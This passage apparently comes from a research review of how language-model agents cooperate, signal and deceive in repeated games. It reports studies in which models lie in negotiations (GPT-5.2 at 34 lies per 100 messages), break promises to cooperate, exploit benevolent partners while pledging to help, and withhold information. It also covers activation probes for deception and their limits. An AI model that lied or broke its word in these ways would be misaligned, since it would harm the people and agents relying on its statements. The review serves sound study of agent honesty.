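A's play in the example matches "always cooperate" perfectly. It doesn't match tit-for-tat, which would have answered B's defections.

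The strategy that best matches B depends on the order of B's moves. If B cooperates in the first four rounds and defects in the last six, the closest strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, with one mismatch. A always cooperates, so B always gets a good payoff and should never switch under that strategy, but it switches to defecting in round five. If B instead alternates between defecting and cooperating for eight rounds and then defects twice, the closest strategy is "always defect", with four mismatches. B's cooperation rate and payoff are the same in both cases.

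If both agents cooperate throughout a game, each agent's actions fit "always cooperate", tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift" equally well, because neither agent has a defection to retaliate against or forgive.

Han and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five models played copies of itself. Most of the agents' play matched none of the four strategies exactly, so a small neural network trained on simulated play picked the most similar one. The network assigned 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels, so a report that a model "plays tit-for-tat" may mean only that its moves resemble tit-for-tat more than the other three strategies. Han and colleagues therefore present the labels as resemblances.

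Their main experiment also shows that a model's cooperation rate can change with the scale of the payoffs. They multiplied every payoff by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory leaves the incentives unchanged. The cooperation rate of xAI's Grok 4.20 ranged from 27% to 91% across these scales. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less, from 37% to 45%.

### When agents fail to cooperate because they are incompetent

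Agents can also get poor results because they are bad at the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate incompetence from unwillingness in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could send any number of pieces and kept a copy of everything they sent. The prompt told them to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

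Yadav and colleagues set the ceiling for an outcome-based measure using a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted each finished task. The program completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, reaching 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, so a low score would suggest that they were not sharing. When software answered all the requests, the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so a low score would suggest incompetence. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

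| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in normal play, but apparently for opposite reasons. Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it or using it. The o3 agents did almost perfectly once they no longer depended on one another to share information.

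Two other results suggest that o3 was unwilling to share. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled its output, from 34 tasks to 100. A keyword search found mentions of withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39.3% of its private reasoning, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But o3 may have misunderstood the rules. One of its thoughts was "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," although senders kept their copies of whatever they sent.

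Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category as o3, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker. In normal play, it answered about 95% of requests truthfully, and the keyword search flagged only 0.1% of its reasoning. When software made the requests, o3-mini also submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. It may have struggled with the number of requests, whether or not it also withheld information.

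### When good results conceal lies

Deals can look fair even when one side has lied to get them. In Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, 13 models negotiated in pairs over cases from a business-school course. The "pie" is the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would get by walking away, and each side's payoff is its share of the pie. The study's main comparison is the difference between the two shares:

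share difference = one side's share − the other side's share

This is close to an exploitation gap, but it can also arise because one side bargains better, without any defection.

In one case, a homeowner can pay a contractor up to $17,000 for a job, and the contractor will accept as little as $7,000. Any price in between gives them a combined gain of $10,000. At $9,500, the homeowner saves $7,500 and the contractor gains $2,500, so their shares are 75% and 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. In one negotiation, the homeowner agent falsely claimed that its maximum was about $9,500, a lie that could not be detected from the final price.

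Zhu and colleagues looked for such lies by giving an LLM judge both sides' private instructions and having it check their factual claims. GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 won almost the same average share, 50.2% and 49.7%, but GPT-5.2 told 34 lies per 100 messages and Grok-3 told 16. The two models would have looked nearly identical to someone who saw only their deals.

Lying more was weakly but statistically significantly associated with greater success. In the cases with several issues to settle, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points higher. GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 differed by less than a fifth of a lie per message, which would correspond to about 0.6 points.

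Another LLM judge scored each negotiator's reputation for qualities such as integrity, collaboration and respectful conduct. The 13 models' average scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.56 for Grok-3-mini, which lied least, to 0.64 for GPT-5.2. This judge had only the transcript and could not compare an agent's claims with its private instructions, so a negotiator that bluffed politely and consistently could earn a good reputation.

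### Why moves do not show intention

As the GRIM calculation showed, a selfish agent can have good reason to cooperate. In CoopEval, an LLM judge classified the reasons models gave in their private reasoning. The most common reasons for cooperating under the mechanisms were to maximise the agent's own payoff and to play a strategy that no player would gain by abandoning. An agent that cooperates for these reasons would probably stop if the mechanism were removed, and the newer models did defect almost every time without one.

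Some cooperative moves are closer to accidents. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o work out which move was best for it and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". When the random choice was to cooperate, it raised the cooperation rate as much as a deliberate choice would have.

An agent that misreads the payoffs can also appear cooperative. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told to be selfish, at every payoff scale. The experiment doesn't establish why, but mistaking the payoffs for rewards could produce this result, because the game stated them as penalties to minimise. At the original scale, an agent whose partner defected received a penalty of 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. If the partner cooperated, the penalties were 2 and 0. A selfish agent that mistook these penalties for rewards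 would cooperate in every round, because cooperating gave the larger number in both cases.

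## When a courteous message tells you what an agent will do

A friendly message does not prove that an agent intends to cooperate, but it could still help predict the agent's next move. "Thank you for working with me" would be useful evidence if agents wrote it much more often before cooperating than before defecting. The argument against expecting this has three premises:

1. Courtesy costs the speaker nothing.
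2. An agent that plans to defect gains as much from courtesy as an agent that plans to cooperate.
3. Developers train models to be courteous, so models write courteously whatever they plan to do.

If all three hold, cooperators and defectors will send equally courteous messages, and courtesy will hardly separate them.

### How much a message reveals

To test a marker, compare how often it comes before each kind of move:

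likelihood ratio = share of cooperative moves preceded by the marker ÷ share of uncooperative moves preceded by it

Suppose an agent cooperates in 100 rounds and defects in another 100, so the probability of cooperation is 50% before you read its messages. It thanks its partner before 95 of the cooperative moves and 93 of the defections. Of those 188 thank-yous, 95 (50.5%) come before cooperation, so a thank-you raises the probability of cooperation by half a percentage point. Now suppose the agent promises to cooperate before 90 of the cooperative moves and 10 of the defections. Of those 100 promises, 90 come before cooperation, so a promise raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

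| | Thanks | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Appears before cooperative moves | 95% | 90% |
| Appears before uncooperative moves | 93% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 9 |
| Chance of cooperation when it appears | 50.5% | 90% |
| Chance of cooperation when it is missing | 41.7% | 10% |
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.53 bits |

A study that reported only the 95% would make the thanks look like an excellent sign of cooperation.

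Mutual information is the average amount by which a message, or its absence, reduces uncertainty about the next move:

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the move before reading the message, which is 1 bit at even odds. H(A | M) is the average uncertainty after reading it. In the promise example, you end up 90% sure of one move or the other whether or not the promise appears. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so checking for the promise removes about 0.53 bits.

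In this example, a missing thank-you is more informative than a thank-you, but it happens in only 12 of the 200 rounds, so it adds little to the average.

The likelihood ratio shows which move a message points to, but mutual information does not. An agent that promised to cooperate before every defection and never before cooperating would score a full bit of mutual information, and its likelihood ratio would be zero. To find the odds of cooperation after a message, you multiply the likelihood ratio by the prior odds. If an agent cooperates in one round in five, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The same promise raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%, while the thanks raises the probability from 20% to 20.3%.

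Past moves can make a courtesy marker seem more predictive than it is. An agent that has cooperated for ten rounds will probably cooperate again, and it may also write friendlier messages, in which case the friendliness adds no information beyond the record of moves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore controlled for earlier moves, and measured about 0.5 bits of information from the markers for agents with neutral or benevolent instructions and 0.02 bits for agents instructed to deceive.

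### What courtesy costs

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of workers produces 1 and pays y for y units of education. The other group produces 2 and pays only y/2. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, so the employer can use it to identify them, even though it adds nothing to their output in this example.

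Education can signal a worker's ability to employers because it is harder for less able workers to get. If it took no money or effort, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. Thanking a partner takes no money or effort for cooperators or defectors, so it doesn't distinguish them. Even an apology with compensation would distinguish them only if offering it were worthwhile for an agent that plans to keep cooperating and not for one that plans to defect.

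The best objection is that agents in repeated play meet every round, so they can build reputations and have them to lose. This is consistent with Spence's account, which describes signalling costs as a substitute for the reputations that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build.

There is some evidence that an audience matters. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game. Across six models, agents contributed something in 59% of cases when they could not talk, 70% when they could only send private messages, and 92% when they could post messages to the whole group. Public messages also make it easier to coordinate, so accountability may not explain the whole difference. In another experiment, deception rose in most of the models tested when punishment was made anonymous, though only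 slightly for GPT-4o, from 0% to 2.4%.

But deception in that study meant announcing one contribution and making a much smaller or larger one. An agent that writes "thanks, everyone" and contributes nothing hasn't announced a contribution, so its partners can't catch it breaking its word, though they may learn to ignore or even resent its thanks. Reputation therefore gives agents a stronger reason to keep promises than to be courteous only in rounds when they cooperate.

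### When both sides want the same thing

A message that takes no effort to send can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if it is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally would also be happiest in the job that suits her, she can tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in both cases, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

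Most situations lie between the two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can communicate, but only vaguely. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants the employer to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. She cannot credibly state an exact number, because the employer would expect her to exaggerate. She can credibly choose between two messages, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above:

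- The employer who hears "low" estimates her ability at 0.15, the middle of that range. After "high", the estimate is 0.65.
- If her ability is 0.25, she would like the employer to believe 0.35. The estimate of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so she honestly says "low".
- If her ability is 0.35, she would like the employer to believe 0.45. Now 0.65 is closer, so she honestly says "high".

Writing b for the amount by which she wants to exaggerate, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 0.25, and from then on no message is informative. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

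Even when honest communication is possible, theory does not guarantee it, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. In the laboratory tests reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), people conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as predicted, but still more than the theory allows. Language models may do the same because they learn from human text, but that needs separate testing.

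In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player wants the other to cooperate, whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, messages convey no information in any equilibrium when the speaker always wants the same action from the listener. Courtesy is more trustworthy when agents share a goal, because a teammate that replies "got it" to a request usually has no reason to pretend. But a shared goal also removes most of the temptation to defect, so there is less defection for courtesy to predict.

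### Why promises can be more informative

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a message about what the speaker will do. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend you want to have dinner with, passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma fails both, at least if the players care only about the stated payoffs. Farrell and Rabin note that people often behave as if they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates, which makes the dilemma more like choosing a restaurant.

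A promise to cooperate can be self-committing when the game is repeated. Suppose an agent promises, "I'll cooperate for as long as you do," in the game with a 70% chance of another round. If its partner believes this and plays GRIM, the agent earns more by keeping the promise than by defecting at once, so the promise is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because an agent that plans to defect also wants to be believed. That agent earns about 7.3 points on average if its partner believes the lie, compared with 3.3 if both defect throughout. Farrell and Rabin suspect that messages like this help in practice even though a liar would send them too.

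"Thank you" cannot be self-committing because it names no move to carry out. An agent that breaks a promise may also face retaliation if its partner notices. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models speakers who can send some messages without penalty and others that carry a penalty if false. As that penalty approaches zero, the model becomes ordinary cheap talk. In these terms, a promise is informative to the extent that the agent would be penalized for breaking it.

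Agents may not do what they say they will. In the simulated conflict of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' statements about their next action were false even when the rules did not permit lying. The false statements included both broken promises of peace and threats that agents did not carry out.

### Does a model's tone depend on its plans?

Training can change a model's tone directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that five models trained on warm, empathetic replies grew steadily warmer during training, but also became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Two agents could therefore differ in warmth because of their training, even if they plan to do the same thing.

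Ordinary training has less predictable effects. In the multiple-choice part of their study of feedback, Zhao and Hawkins tested four models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. They compared the answers each model gave with no stated goal to those it gave when told to make the performer feel good. If this training made models kind by default, the two sets of answers should have become more alike. Instead, the correlation between them fell for the three larger models, from 0.57 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.73 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 72B, and from 0.19 to 0.10 for Mixtral. It rose only for the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that often failed to do the task.

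When people and models wrote their own feedback, both used more compliments and other positive politeness for better performances. The models tended to hedge even when the performance was better, but human evaluators still preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons.

The same experiment provides the best evidence that tone can depend on purpose. Evaluators saw two pieces of feedback, one written for a given goal, such as being kind or being informative, and one for a different goal. They picked the one that fitted the given goal 75% of the time when models wrote the feedback and 66% when people did. The models' wording therefore reflected their goals at least as clearly as people's did. However, the models had no reason to hide their goals, as a defector would.

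An agent's wording can also hint that it is lying. In *RogueAI* (2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents, one of which had been told to lie, and then chose which to shut off. The lying agent used at least one hedge, such as "perhaps" or "probably", in 29.8% of its replies, compared with 16.6% for the truthful agent. It also asked visitors three times as many questions. One hedged reply raises the probability that an agent is the liar from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The mutual information between hedging and lying is about 0.02 bits per reply.

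These small clues add up over a conversation. A simple classifier that compared the two agents' hedges, questions, ellipses and word counts picked the liar in 75.6% of the games, while the visitors did so in 56.6%. The classifier relied on exactly one of the two agents lying, which is rarely the case in practice, and the experiment used only one model and three scenarios. Still, the results show that a model's style can vary with its intentions.

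That doesn't make courtesy a sign of cooperation, because hedging is a form of negative politeness. A politeness score that counted hedges would have scored the liar higher for using them.

In other settings the difference almost disappears. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew. Every player used Meta's Llama 3.2. Nearly everything either side said was a suggestion or instruction, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." The impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials, and they deceived mainly by being vague. This agrees with the Werewolf games, where politeness did not differ by role. The liar in *RogueAI* was explicitly told to lie and had to answer direct questions, which may have made its style easier to detect.

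### Strategic content and generic text

Agents often cooperate more when they can exchange messages. This alone doesn't show that the messages reveal what the senders will do, because any text added to a model's prompt can change its choice. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*.

In one experiment, pairs of agents using four small open models played ten-round matches of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 matches, each agent sent one sentence before every round. Messages reduced the rate at which agents changed their move from one round to the next from 63.8% to 18.9%. They also raised the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82%. The effect on switching varied widely between models. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched moves every round,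 and messages largely stopped this. The switching rate fell by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

Lorè and colleagues then replayed the agents' decisions with the latest message changed. One replacement was "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." They sometimes labelled this as unrelated text and sometimes as a message from the partner. For each version, they calculated the chance that the agent would switch moves from one round to the next. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced that chance by, compared with no message, so negative numbers mean more switching.

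| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The real message reduced Qwen's switching more than the unrelated text did, so its content mattered. Much of the unrelated text's effect came from making Qwen more decisive within each round. The real message did this too, and also kept Qwen's preference steadier between rounds. For Falcon, sentences about the sky and grass reduced switching as much as a real message did. All four models switched less with a real message than with nonsense from the partner, but Gemma and Granite switched no less with a real message than with silence.

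These results show how a message affects the agent that reads it, not how well it predicts the sender's move, and no version tested a message containing only thanks. They also show that a rise in cooperation after adding messages is weak evidence that the messages were informative. Qwen responded just as strongly when the researchers relabelled its own message as its partner's, although that message contained no information about the partner.

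Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the models as they played the prisoner's dilemma, and found a pattern that differed between messages about mutual benefit and messages about self-interest. Removing this pattern from one of Qwen's later layers raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, so its steady play depended on the pattern. They did not test whether removing an arbitrary pattern would have had the same effect.

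The agents' responses to a message also depended on what their partner had just done. In a further replay, the partner's message was either "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round" or a statement that it would put its own score first. When the partner had just chosen the move that means cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma's expected switching was 11.9 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one. When the partner had chosen the other move, it was 24.3 points lower with the selfish message. Averaging over both histories would have hidden most of this response. A likelihood ratio can hide differences in the same way, so researchers should calculate it separately for messages sent after cooperation and after defection.

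## Promises to cooperate followed by defection

How reliably an agent keeps its promise to cooperate depends on the model, its instructions and the game. The clearest evidence about instructions comes from a November 2026 study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, in which agents almost always kept their promises under one prompt and broke most of them under another that differed by two sentences.

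### An agent with permission to deceive

All the agents ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds. The software reversed each move with a probability of 10%, and the prompt warned that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. For every pairing of three types of agent, the researchers ran 15 games with messages and 15 without:

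- Neutral agents had no aim except their own long-run interest.
- Benevolent agents had instructions to value the opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend their score against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents had instructions to put their own payoff first. Their prompt added that they "may consider how to mislead or deceive your opponent".

The paper describes the deceptive agents as instructed to deceive, although their prompt is closer to permitting it. Either way, the researchers introduced the idea of deception. The neutral agents ran on the same model without that suggestion, so comparing the two types shows how much the deceptive agents' instructions changed the model's behaviour.

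The researchers used pattern matching to find messages that promised cooperation, then compared them with the moves the agents had chosen before any accidental reversal. They also counted it as a lie when an agent passed off a deliberate defection as an accident.

| | Neutral | Benevolent | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative signals the agent broke | 1.1% | 0% | 84% |
| Information about the next move | 0.49 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.02 bits |

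Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of the rounds in which they cooperated. The likelihood ratio for cooperation is 0.75 / 0.89, or 0.84, so a promise was very weak evidence of defection. If such an agent cooperates in 20% of rounds, a promise lowers the probability that it will cooperate in that round to about 17%.

The accidental reversals gave these promises some cover, because a partner could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

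Agents can also keep their promises without cooperating much. Benevolent agents broke none of their promises, but they cooperated in only 33% of rounds when they could talk, up from 28% when they could not. Messages did help neutral agents return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, raising the chance from 9% to 22%.

Deception earned little in the two-player game. In the paper's payoff table, a deceptive agent earned 1.63 points per round against a benevolent partner, which earned 1.68. Against a neutral partner, it earned 1.69 and the partner earned 1.55. Two neutral agents playing together earned 2.33 each. A deceptive agent's partners could stop cooperating with it, which left both sides close to the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. The table is not labeled with a condition, but its ranking of the three agent types matches the ranking in the games with messages.

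The researchers then simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. They repeated the simulation with resampled games to see how much the result depended on chance. With messages, a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the repeats and deceptive agents died out. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents was stable in 26% of the repeats.

### The activation probe

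Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of deception inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from them. The researchers took activations from layer 32 of Gemma's 48 layers, at the point where a deceptive agent stated its intended action.

The test used rounds in which the agent had promised to cooperate but the record showed a defection. In some of these rounds the agent had chosen to defect, and in others it had chosen to cooperate but the software had reversed the move. The partner saw the same thing in both cases, and the probe had to tell the two cases apart. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

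| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 |
| Words of the message | 0.65 |
| Words of the private reasoning | 0.50 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probe's score fell to 0.39, so it had not succeeded merely by recognising which game an example came from. The wording of the messages only weakly indicated whether the agent had meant to break its word, which is the most important result for anyone scoring text.

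The perfect AUC may be imprecise because only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental reversals, which would have left about five in each of the five test sets. The imbalance between the groups does not itself distort the AUC.

A more serious problem is that the two groups differ in the action the agent chose, and the probe read the activations just as the agent was stating that action. The probe could have scored perfectly by detecting whether the model was about to write "Cooperate" or "Defect", without detecting deception. A better test would compare agents that all defect, some after announcing it and some after promising to cooperate.

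The researchers did not test whether altering the activations changed the agent's behaviour, which they suggest as future work. Lorè and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Experiments by Max Fomin and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) in *Language–Action Decoupling*, give another reason for doubt. In those experiments, monitors of internal states mostly picked up the prompt or what the model was already doing, not what it would do later.

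### A liar that raises the group's total

In the four-player apple game, a deceptive agent earned many more points when the agents could talk. The table shows average points per round for one deceptive agent in a group with three benevolent ones.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Exploitation gap | 1.62 | 5.75 |
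| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The total rose by 11%, while each benevolent agent lost more than a third of its earnings. Three neutral agents grouped with a deceptive agent did even worse. Each neutral agent's payoff fell from 2.03 to 1.21, while the deceptive agent's rose from 3.92 to 7.87 and the group's total rose from 10.01 to 11.50.

The deceptive agent achieved this by harvesting while claiming to clean. It made a first-person pledge to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, compared with 0.3% for benevolent agents and none for neutral ones. Other members of its groups cleaned in 62–63% of rounds without messages and 71–78% with them. Their extra cleaning kept more apples growing, and because they harvested in fewer rounds, the deceptive agent shared the crop with fewer others.

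Promising to cooperate and then defecting failed in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent can respond to a liar by defecting against it. The same kind of deception succeeded in the apple game because nobody can exclude the liar from the harvest, and an agent that stops cleaning hurts the other cleaners too.

With messages, three benevolent agents and one neutral agent earned 8.67 in total. Replacing the neutral agent with a deceptive one raised the total to 11.27. A measure that uses only the group's total payoff would therefore wrongly rate the group with the deceptive agent as more cooperative, an error that the exploitation gap makes obvious.

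### Announcements written by the experimenters

Agents also break promises when nobody has suggested deception. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They had written all the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same temptations.

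They counted any departure from the announcement as a lie, even one that helped others. In one game, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. Suppose you announce 5 and someone else announces 2. Keeping your word earns you 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. Dropping to 2 earns you 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 and doesn't reduce anyone else's earnings. The researchers call this a win-win lie.

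A selfish lie benefits the liar and harms the group. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal is worth $5 and costs $2, and an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gains $3. If one diner promises to order the cheap meal but orders the expensive one, while the other four order the cheap meal, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each.

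Models took 72.9% of the opportunities for win-win lies and 38.4% of those for selfish lies. The next table gives each model's overall rate of broken announcements and its rate in a five-player public goods game where players could contribute up to five tokens. Every broken announcement in that game was selfish, meaning the model gave less than it had announced.

| Model | All six games | Public goods game |
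|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% |

The average over all models and games was 56.6%, but this isn't an estimate of how often models break their word in general, because the rates depend partly on which announcements the researchers assigned. In a game where they assigned each amount from 0 to 5 equally often, a model that always contributes nothing would "lie" in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B had this same rate. In a game with two actions, a model that always chooses the same one would score 50%.

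The overall rates also don't show differences in who is harmed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B have the same average rate, but in the public goods game Qwen gave less than it had announced far more often than Claude did.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an announcement assigned to it would probably break its own too. But a model might treat words it did not choose as less binding, and so keep its own announcements more often. Most models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking an announcement.

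### Announcements written by the models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, let the models write their own announcements. It used the same six games with groups of five agents, and repeated each game for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made public announcements in turn, and then chose their actions. The prompt asked them to maximise their own outcome but did not tell them to deceive. It asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

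The percentages below are the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Bar that is only fun if under half the group goes | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake that collapses if overfished | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Task that needs at least one volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
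| Public goods game | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Reward set by the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently the most honest. Llama broke the fewest announcements at the lake and the most in the public goods game. A single honesty score for each model would hide most of this variation.

The diner's dilemma also shows that an agent can break its announcement by cooperating. GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements at almost the same rate. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, so its groups earned $2.00 each, the payoff when everyone defects. Llama announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and its groups earned $2.99 each, almost the $3.00 that full cooperation pays. Anyone who knew Llama's habits could have used its false announcements to predict its cooperation.

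Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. By then, GPT-5.2 agents were honest about contributing almost nothing, and they earned 5.03 each, almost exactly the 5.00 they would get if nobody contributed. Claude agents earned 6.07, a little over two-fifths of the way from 5.00 to the 7.50 available from full cooperation.

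Agents also broke promises to cooperate when the researchers put one Claude agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents to play the diner's dilemma. In the first round, about 90% of the announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth, every agent truthfully announced that it would order the expensive one. The agents' average trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although they ordered the expensive meal and earned $2.00 in every round. A measure based on trust ratings would have shown a large improvement in a group that never cooperated.

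Llama, by contrast, tended to order the cheap meal when other agents announced that they would. When a single Llama agent was grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned $0.82 per round while they earned $2.37. In a group with four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 while they earned $2.62. Llama did not earn less in every mixture, since the paper's table shows two Llama agents earning $2.85 more than the three GPT-5.2 agents in their group.

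Two studies discussed earlier put these rates in context. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents lied without permission and lied more when explicitly permitted to. When Lorè and colleagues let four small models talk, without mentioning deception to them, average payoffs rose in all four games, by between 0.4 and 1.0 points per agent per round. Agents can therefore benefit from communication even though nothing binds them to their messages.

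### Qwen's promises and Grok's defections

Seyedin and colleagues ran a five-player public goods game and counted an announcement as deceptive if the agent's contribution differed from it by more than 5 of the 20 tokens or more than 25% of the stated amount. In the first experiment, where agents had no manager and could not talk, Qwen Plus never contributed and Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases.

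Qwen made 143 explicit promises across the study, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke about 19 of them (13.3%). The paper puts this rate at roughly ten times that of any other model. Grok's deception rate was 0.9%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that Qwen "promises and lies", while Grok defects honestly.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Neither model could make a promise in the first experiment, so the deception rates must come from other experiments. Grok mostly defected when it could not send messages, but it contributed in 95% of cases once agents could post public messages. It therefore had few occasions to announce a defection honestly or lie about one.

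Qwen better illustrates how promises can be unreliable but still useful. It kept about 87% of its explicit promises, so the number it stated was usually a good guide to its contribution. Its record was worse in some conditions. With public messages but no manager, it contributed in 55.5% of cases, and the researchers flagged 33.5% of its messages that stated or implied a contribution. When private messages were also allowed, the figures were 62% and 20.3%.

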